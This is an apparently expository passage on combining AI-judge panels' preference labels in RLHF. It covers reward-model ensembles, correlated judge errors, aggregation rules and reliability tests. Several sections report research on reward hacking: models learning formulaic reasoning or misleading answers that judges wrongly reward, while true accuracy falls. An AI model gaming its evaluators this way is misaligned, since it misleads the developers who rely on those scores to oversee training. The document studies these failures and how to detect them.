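The MaxMin-RLHF run appears to have used equal groups, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The advantage for the second group was 8 points in that row, and 2 to 3 points for two other pairs of groups. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only 50 test prompts. GPT-4 also simulated the users and judged the results.

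The standard objection is that the rule gives a small group enormous power, because the training objective doesn't account for group size. In the table of four replies, the rule would choose D, which has the lowest average benefit, even if only one user were in crisis instead of 20. As Wu and Bodhwani note, the data for narrower groups may come from far fewer respondents, so a group may look worst off only by chance.

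Groups with unreliable labels have the same influence on training. If a few careless judges form a cluster, their reward model may learn a meaningless preference, and training will keep optimising for that preference whenever its reward is the lowest. A developer could require a minimum group size and check that each reward model predicts new labels from its own group.

Preference labels don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms, so they can't show which group is worst off. A comparison of the groups' rewards therefore depends on how the developer sets the zero point and scale of each reward model.

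Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a milder form of caution that doesn't require known groups. They trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without recording which was which, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

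They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. The model ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when answers were compared by their average score, and 13.4% of the time when they were compared by a score near the bottom of the range. With the lower score, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%.

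## Training against a panel without rewarding its mistakes

The aggregation rules described so far work on answers that already exist. During training, the language model keeps writing new answers and learns from those that score highest. It can raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting the judges' mistakes, and the latter is called reward hacking. When reward hacking goes so far that real quality falls while the score rises, researchers call it over-optimization.

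### Why accurate labels can fail in training

Suppose a panel overrates one reply in a hundred by three points out of ten. In an evaluation on ordinary replies, this adds 0.03 points to the average score, too little to notice. Now suppose the model writes 64 equally good replies to the grieving user and keeps the one with the highest score. There is a 47% chance that the panel overrates at least one of the 64, in which case the model keeps an overrated reply.

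*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in a simulation. A "gold" reward model replaced human judges and labelled the data used to train other reward models. As optimization raised the score from one of these models, the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall when training used no separate reward model, so DPO does not avoid the problem.

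AI judges with written criteria have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o mini's score for those answers climbed to 72%. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, so by Claude's standard the last 360 steps made the model worse. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Harsher grading by Claude could explain its lower scores, but not why they fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

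The penalty for drifting from the original model limits the damage from the judges' errors. In the formula behind DPO, where $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds against a correctly rated answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the resulting loss of quality, which contains a similar exponential of the judge's error.

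A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show which of its mistakes a model will learn to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies how often the untrained model writes each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the model writes one kind 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those answers, 1.2% of all answers earn an undeserved reward. If the model writes another kind only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of them, the figure is 0.45%, so training should reinforce the more common kind first.

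The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs on mathematics problems. The flaw with the highest product came first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The judge's ordinary accuracy was a worse guide than guessing. The researchers had planted the flaws in the starting model because it produced them too rarely on its own for exploitation to begin in runs of this length.

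### What reward-model ensembles fixed and what they left

An early defence was to train several reward models and combine their scores. Such an ensemble is a panel whose judges have usually learned from the same labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model again stood in for people, and in some tests the researchers flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate human disagreement.

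When each rule chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the scores still led to over-optimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules needed a small penalty for drift to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

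These results are probably better than a developer should expect, because the mistakes in the labels were random flips, with no consistent bias for all five reward models to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human labels for two of its three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, again varying only the random seed, and built five reward models from each. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

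This variety made ensembles useful. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble of five that were pretrained differently. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though taking the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was worse overall.

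The ensembles still rewarded mistakes that all their members made. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and less specific. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way to unfamiliar answers, so these errors couldn't be detected from disagreement between the models.

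*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reduced the computing resources that an ensemble needs. One reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. Averaging the outputs still doesn't correct the errors they share.

### Shared errors and separate errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus bias plus noise, and describes reward hacking as training that increases the bias. For a panel, it matters whether the judges have the same errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. In the simplest version of their model, judge $j$'s score for answer $a$ is

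$$s_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a)$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s own error. In the grieving user's case, $c$ might come from all the judges favoring headings, and $u_5$ from judge 5 misreading a sentence. A judge may also overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, but that doesn't affect which answer wins.

Averaging the scores of $J$ judges keeps all of $c$, while the separate errors partly cancel. If these errors are independent of each other and of $c$, the variance of the average error is

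$$v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, has an expected value of

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error doesn't appear in this expression, because it moves every judge's score by the same amount. The table illustrates this for five judges whose individual errors each have a variance of 1.

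| Correlation between judges' errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The panel whose judges agree most is the least accurate of the three, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose it.

No analysis of the scores alone can solve this. Suppose the five judges give reply B scores of 8, 8, 9, 8 and 7. B might deserve an 8, with errors of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, or it might deserve a 6, with errors of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The scores and the disagreement are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity remains unless the developer has outside evidence of quality or makes further assumptions, as CARE does when it assumes that the strongest factor is quality.

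### How far a search can exploit the errors

Suppose the model writes $K$ answers and the panel's average score decides which to keep. The winner's score will tend to overstate its quality, because a lucky error helps an answer to win. Afrin and Shihab show that, after setting aside any generosity towards the whole prompt, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance $v$. The next table gives the bound when each judge's errors have a variance of 1.

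| Answers searched | One judge | Five judges, errors correlated at 0.5 | Five independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.23 | 1.29 |
| 4,096 | 4.08 | 3.16 | 1.82 |

With 64 answers, five independent judges reduce the bound by more than half, but five correlated judges reduce it by less than a quarter. The correlated judges count as 1.67 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring the bound below 2.04. Searching more answers slowly raises all the bounds.

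These figures are upper bounds. If all 64 answers were equally good and a single judge's errors were independent and normal, the average overstatement would be about 2.34 rather than 2.88. It is smaller still when the answers differ in quality, because the winner's lead then partly reflects a real difference in quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

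The bound on the quality lost relative to the best answer in the set is twice as large. But the actual loss in the simulations was at most 12% of that bound, so an answer with an inflated score isn't necessarily a bad choice.

Training can also do more damage than the bound implies, because the bound holds only if the spread of the panel's errors stays the same as the search proceeds. Repeated training can move the model towards unfamiliar answers on which the judges are much less reliable.

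Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training itself. They prove that, as an ensemble grows, the ideally trained model approaches one trained on the ensemble members' long-run average reward. The ensemble therefore removes the problem if that average is correct, but if the average is biased, a larger ensemble only makes the model learn the bias more reliably.

### Tests with real reward models

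Afrin and Shihab tested several rules on five reward models from three families. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. They tuned the rules on 120 of the problems and tested them on another 120.

| Rule | Problems on which it chose a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
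| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights that allow for shared error | 10.8% |

At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 36.7% of the test problems, but every rule failed to choose a correct answer on most of those problems. The differences from the mean are one to three problems, and none is statistically clear.

Across all possible panels, using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the winner's score overstated its quality. The panel was better at preventing inflated scores than at selecting good answers. One reason may be that its members made similar mistakes. In an earlier test with different questions, four of these reward models, from all three families, were worth only about 1.5 independent votes.

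The researchers also tried to use real data to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error. With 80 pairs of answers, one from each of the remaining problems, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

In an exploratory DPO experiment, Afrin and Shihab tested whether the prompts on which judges disagree most make better training data than randomly chosen ones. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of prompts, using the panel's mean score to label preferences, and ran the comparison with three random seeds. A held-out judge scored the copies trained on divisive prompts higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference of 0.023 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment doesn't establish whether divisive prompts help. It also didn't compare training under a panel with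 training under one judge.

### A panel whose reward rose while accuracy fell

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model against a panel. They gave school mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B-Base and asked an AI judge whether each answer was correct, without showing the judge the right answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

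When the model judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the real answers. But after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that the judge accepted whether or not the answer was right.

They then used a panel of the model itself and fixed versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo, and averaged the four rewards. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

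Averaging logarithms already gives extra weight to an objection. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 0.31. So a fairly cautious rule failed too. However, the judges were small and one of them was the model in training, so a stronger panel might have taken longer to fail.

Giving the judge a few right answers worked better than using extra judges. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts included the right answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did so for 1%.

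The researchers could see the collapse because every problem had a known answer, but there is no known answer for how to reply to a grieving user. If a model learned to write replies that all five judges overrated, the developer would see scores and agreement rise, just as they would if the replies were really improving. The developer also couldn't prevent the collapse by giving the judges the right answer to one prompt in a hundred. The closest substitute for known answers is a steady supply of judgements from the people whose preferences the label should represent.

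In matters of taste, a preference shared by all the judges is a mistake only if it differs from the preferences the model is meant to match. If every judge on an AI panel prefers advice but most users want room to talk, the panel's scores won't show the mismatch.

### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

The minimum rule uses the lowest score from any judge. The penalty rule that Coste and colleagues tested subtracts a multiple of the variance between the judges' scores from their mean $\bar s$:

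$$\bar s - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2$$

The table applies the three rules to four possible replies, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5.

| Reply | Scores from judges 1 to 5 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate, and rated correctly | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| One judge badly overrates it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Contested for good reasons | 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
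| Deserves a 5, but every judge overrates it | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The minimum and the penalty both prevent one judge's mistake from ranking a reply above the adequate one. They also lower the score of the contested reply, which three judges consider the best of the four. The reply that every judge overrates ranks first under all three rules, and its lead over the contested reply is larger under the minimum and the penalty than under the mean.

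Taking the lowest of the judges' scores is best when one judge's objection should be enough to reject an answer, for example because it might be dangerous. The scores must be on a common scale, or the harshest judge will always set the combined score. Reward models trained on preference labels have no natural zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss to keep the models' scores centred near zero.

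The disagreement penalty is a milder form of caution. It suits questions of fact, where disagreement usually means that at least one judge is wrong. For questions of taste, the mean is the safer default because it doesn't penalize answers that the judges disagree about.

When Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a model on the plain average of several judges' scores, it did no better than the model trained under the best single judge. When they gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, the resulting model beat every single-judge version on both the medical and the science test.

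Many of those questions have answers that an expert could call right or wrong. On contested items, dropping the answers that divide the judges would train the model only on what the panel agrees about, and judges 4 and 5 would lose what influence they had.

### Fresh labels, early stopping and held-out judges

The panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its judges share, so other defences bring in new evidence or limit how far training goes. One is to collect fresh labels on the model's current answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model on the current model's behaviour so that the reward model stays matched to the model it scores. The survey adds that keeping judges reliable under sustained training is still an unsolved problem.

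New labels from the same AI judges would repeat their shared errors, so people should provide at least some of them. Those people need to see answers that every judge rated highly, because the judges won't disagree when they all make the same error.

Stopping training early takes less compute and can work well. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking by dropping a random 30% or 50% of the judge's criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, but it hardly changed the peak score. The ordinary run had reached 67.5% at its peak, so stopping it there would have gained more.

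Knowing when to stop training is difficult. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four of their main runs, even when a stronger panel's score had peaked much earlier.

They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the judge's criteria in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely those answers would have been without the criteria. When that gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the criteria. In each run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the stronger panel's peak. But this signal can't show whether the criteria are good.

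A held-out judge scores the model's answers but never influences training. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as held-out judges to check models trained under one judge. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three held-out judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

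But the held-out judges' preferences depended on the criteria. The three judges preferred the medical model trained under gpt-oss-120b to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. Judges from different developers can share an error because they have the same instructions, so a held-out judge needs different instructions as well as a different developer.

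Strong held-out judges can also make the training judge's mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write misleading answers that also scored highly with stronger judges and on a popular benchmark.

On questions of taste, the result may depend on which held-out judge is used. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model scored highly tended to get lower scores from the other. A developer relying on either one might stop training at the wrong point or keep the wrong model. Before using a held-out judge to decide when to stop, the developer can ask people with different standards to compare answers from early and late in training,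 and check that the judge's scores move in the same direction as those people's preferences.

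## Checking whether the combined labels and the trained model can be trusted

Finding a fault in the labels before training takes fewer resources than finding it in the finished model. Developers can first run the checks that need only the judges, and save human labels for faults those checks can't detect.

### Repeat labels and swapped answers

The simplest check is to give a judge the same pair again. If the verdict changes, any single label from that judge is partly due to chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdict never changed on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model won overall in every run, so this instability matters more for labelling individual pairs than for ranking models.

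The majority of repeated verdicts is more stable than a single verdict, but it can take many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took 11 runs on average to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. A developer can save money by doing more runs only for the pairs on which the first two or three disagree.

A judge can also give almost the same verdicts every time it is run and still be unreliable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how well 14 judges agreed with themselves across runs, using Krippendorff's alpha, and how often swapping the order of the answers changed their verdicts. The table shows the results for five of the judges.

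| Judge | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |

Qwen was the most repeatable of all 14 judges, but it often repeatedly favoured the response in a particular position. Published self-agreement figures also vary widely, so developers need to measure their own judge with their own prompt. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports self-agreement of only 0.27 to 0.56 for three judges on MT-Bench.

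A verdict that changes after a swap doesn't always mean that the judge is poor, because a judge with no real preference may choose by position. A stable verdict doesn't show that the judge is fair either, because a judge that always prefers longer answers, or answers from its own model family, can pass both checks. The audit for family preference is therefore still necessary.

### Easy items and split items

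A judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on how many easy items the test contains, so a single figure can be misleading. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) show this in *AURA-Eval*. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents, models that act through software tools, notice risks and respond safely. AI judges label how well the agent recognised the risk, what kind of action it took and whether that action was safe. The researchers compared five judges with human labels on 243 samples.

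| Votes of the five judges | Samples | Panel's most common verdict correct | Individual judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 86 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Split, with one verdict ahead | 140 | 63.6% | 44.3% to 60.7% |
| Tied | 17 | no verdict | 23.5% to 64.7% |

The 63.6% can be calculated from the published totals. Excluding tied samples, the panel's overall accuracy was 76.5%, but it was higher on easy samples and lower on hard ones. The researchers deliberately included many samples with split votes, so the panel would probably score higher on a typical set.

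The judges apparently did not help to create the reference labels, which would have made the 97.7% mean little. Three people labelled each sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, and reviewers then settled the unresolved cases. The paper doesn't say whether the reviewers saw the verdicts, but all three labellers disagreed on only 11 samples. However, the panel's votes did influence which samples the researchers chose.

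Other features of the test make high agreement easier to reach than it would be on questions of taste. People and judges followed the same detailed definitions, and the judges received a written explanation of the risk before deciding whether an action was safe. The researchers also dropped eight samples because the request was ambiguous or several labels were defensible. By that standard, they would have dropped the two replies to the grieving user. The result also comes from only 86 unanimous samples, so it is compatible with a true accuracy from about 92% to 99%.

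People may disagree about split items too, so low accuracy on those items doesn't necessarily mean that the judges are bad. It is fairer to compare how well the judges agree with people to how well people agree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made this comparison with five AI judges and three people. Agreement between AI and people was 88% of the human level for task quality, but only 58% and 66% for two more subjective criteria applied to the same items.

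### Why unanimity is weak evidence

Measuring agreement between judges can't detect mistakes that they all share, and such mistakes can be common. If three judges each accept 40% of false claims, all three will accept 6.4% of them if they err independently, but 40% if they all accept the same ones.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often three small judges, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all made the same mistake. They changed a number or a name in true statements to make them false. They counted unanimous mistakes only on statements that GPT-4o correctly rejected, to exclude those that were too hard. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the statements with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. All three accepted 3.1% of those with a wrong name, 18 times the expected rate.

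Larger judges did not solve the problem. Of 190 false scientific claims, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21, compared with 10 for the small panel.

A common way to save money is to check only the items on which judges disagree. The next table shows what this missed when Zhou and Lin tested statements about numbers. They checked an item by giving the same judges a trusted reference text and asking them again.

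| Statements checked | False statements accepted | True statements accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which judges disagreed | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Those the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Every false statement that remained under the second policy had unanimous support. Checking every statement the majority accepted removed these mistakes with almost the same effort, but it couldn't recover true statements that the majority had wrongly rejected.

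Zhou and Lin use a labelled sample to decide when this extra checking is worthwhile. They check whether judges miss the same false statements and whether unanimous mistakes are more common than chance would produce. This rule is not guaranteed to work, and a panel that passes on one kind of claim may fail on another. The references were also ideal. When a simple search engine supplied them for the scientific claims, the panel still accepted few false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell from about 60% to 30%.

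Unanimous answers are less reliable on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI-generated answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical tests, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a test of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the models to play devil's advocate did not change any of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them retrieved counter-evidence changed 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

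Judges can also share a mistaken idea of what people like. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked AI judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of something. Panels with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes. Checking judges on questions like these therefore requires outside evidence from people.

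### The alternative annotator test

Once a developer has human labels that played no part in choosing or fitting the judges, the next problem is deciding how much agreement is enough. An AI judge that matches the human majority 68% of the time may be poor on an easy task and excellent on a contested one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore ask whether the AI matches a group of people at least as well as one of its own members does:

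1. Have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and have the AI judge label them too.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, compare how well the AI and that person match the remaining people.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. A tie counts towards both.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the AI's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
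5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the five judges in the grieving user example are people, and the AI chooses A, as judges 1 to 3 did. When the developer leaves out judge 4, the AI agrees with three of the remaining four judges and judge 4 agrees with one, so the AI wins. When the developer leaves out judge 1, the AI and judge 1 each agree with two of the remaining four, so they tie.

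An AI that always chose the majority's favourite would never lose such a comparison. Calderon and colleagues prove that such an AI is the optimal judge under their test when the labels are categories, so a judge can get a perfect result while ignoring every minority view. The test is also lenient when votes are close, since an AI that chose B would tie with all five people.

The researchers tested six AI models from 2024 on ten datasets. With basic prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling, although GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time. MT-Bench had only 120 items, with about two labels each, so the test may have been too weak to detect a good judge. All four GPT and Gemini models passed easily on a task about how articles frame climate change.

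Results also differed within a task. GPT-4o passed overall when it assessed emotional support for queer teenagers, but every model failed on four of the ten qualities. The models often struggled when a judgement required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, which would be worrying if they were judging replies to bereaved people.

### When different people label different items

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items, as in most preference datasets. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. After many random draws, the AI passes if the data give strong evidence that it raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha for the human panel is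 0.4, alpha for the mixed panel must stay above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step prompts, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness. About 100 items were often enough.

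The test is least useful when people disagree most. It can't show whether the human labels contain a useful signal, and in simulations an AI that answered at random sometimes passed when the people's alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha. Like any comparison with people, the test also misses mistakes that the AI and the people share.

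### Results by group of raters

A judge can pass a test against the combined labels and still represent some users badly. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, an AI that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

They then tested models on real ratings of how safe AI conversations were, with the raters divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the combined ratings, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters.

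This result needs checking before anyone drops a judge. A pass requires strong statistical evidence, so an adequate judge can fail in one of 13 groups by chance. All three models failed against the same human ratings, so their failures are not independent. Alpha among the raters was also only 0.20, the recommended minimum. Collecting more ratings from that group would be a sensible next step.

A judge can pass in every group without representing everyone within each group. Omar and colleagues also suggest a stricter version of the test for datasets without group labels, in which an AI judge fails if it makes the panel agree noticeably more than people do. This would catch some judges that always side with the majority.

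### Estimating the reliability of one verdict

All these checks assess a judge or a panel as a whole. A developer deciding which labels to send to people also needs to know which individual verdicts are doubtful. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this without human labels, using the probabilities that AI judges give to each answer. They fit a model that predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses and the judge's own habits, then calculate three warning signs:

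- Uncertainty is high when the panel's average predicted preference is close to 50%.
- Mismatch is high when a judge's own probability differs from the prediction based on the other judges, or when the judge is unsure.
- Sensitivity is high when a new answer order or different instructions would be expected to move the judges' probabilities a lot.

The method converts each sign to a percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, by comparing it with other unlabelled items. It then combines the three into a risk score:

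$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\big]^{1/3}$$

where $z_U$, $z_C$ and $z_S$ are the percentiles for uncertainty, mismatch and sensitivity. Values of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk of about 0.79. One very high value is enough to raise the score sharply. In one example from Chatbot Arena, the panel unanimously chose the answer that the user had rejected. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, but sensitivity was at the very top of its range, so the risk score was 0.97.

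The table shows how often the panel's majority was wrong, first on all test items and then on the half that each method ranked safest.

| Benchmark | All items | Safest half by closeness of the vote | Safest half by best of four simpler measures | Safest half by risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
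| LLMBar | 37.1% | 31.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

The risk score did best on all five, though the last two had only 83 and 40 test items. It was also best on average at finding mistakes among items where at least 80% of the judges agreed.

The scores are better for deciding what people should review first than for certifying labels. Even in the safest half of Chatbot Arena, the panel disagreed with the user on nearly one pair in five, though some of that disagreement is ordinary variation in taste. All three signs can also be low when every judge is confidently and stably wrong in the same way. Nor does a high score prove a label is wrong, since a contested pair may score high because the judges hold different standards.

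### Checking the trained model

Good labels don't guarantee a good model, because training can exploit mistakes too rare to show up in a sample of labels. The final test should use new prompts. People and AI judges who took no part in the labelling should compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which.

Human checks are essential because AI judges may favour different things than people do. *DSArena* (2026) compared people's choices with those of three AI judges on 500 pairs of data analyses by AI agents. People chose the analysis with the longer report 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the judges. The judges chose the analysis that had used more software tools 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for people. The judges also gave more weight to statistical justification, while people cared more about visual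 clarity. An agent trained on those judges' labels might learn to do more visible work without producing a report that people liked better.

An average score can also hide a loss for some users. Suppose people rate the original and trained models' replies to bereaved users out of ten:

| Users | Share of users | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want room to talk | 60% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
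| Want advice | 40% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Average | | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The average rises and the trained model wins 60% of comparisons, but it serves 40% of users worse than before. Reporting results for each group, or at least the full spread of ratings, would show this.

If the aim was to preserve the range of views, the developer can also have each model write 20 replies to the same prompt and ask people to classify each one. A model that used to write both kinds but now writes only replies like A has lost that range, however highly people rate its replies. For a reward model, the developer can collect the held-out pairs where it predicts a 60% preference for one answer and check that about 60% of individual human votes favour that answer.

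### Dividing a budget of human labels

Suppose a panel of five AI judges has labelled 1,000 pairs, agreeing on 600 and splitting on 400. The developer can afford 600 human labels, enough for three people to label each of 200 pairs. Unknown to the developer, the panel's winner differs from most users' favourite on 10% of the unanimous pairs and 35% of the split ones. The panel is therefore wrong on 60 unanimous pairs and 140 split ones, or 20% of all pairs.

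The table compares three ways of choosing the 200 pairs. The margins of error are in percentage points at 95% confidence, and are calculated as if every human majority were correct.

| Choice of pairs | Unanimous pairs checked | Split pairs checked | Margin of error, unanimous | Margin of error, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the split pairs | 0 | 200 | no estimate | 6.6 |
| 100 at random, 100 more from the split pairs | about 60 | about 140 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
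| All at random | about 120 | about 80 | 5.4 | 10.5 |

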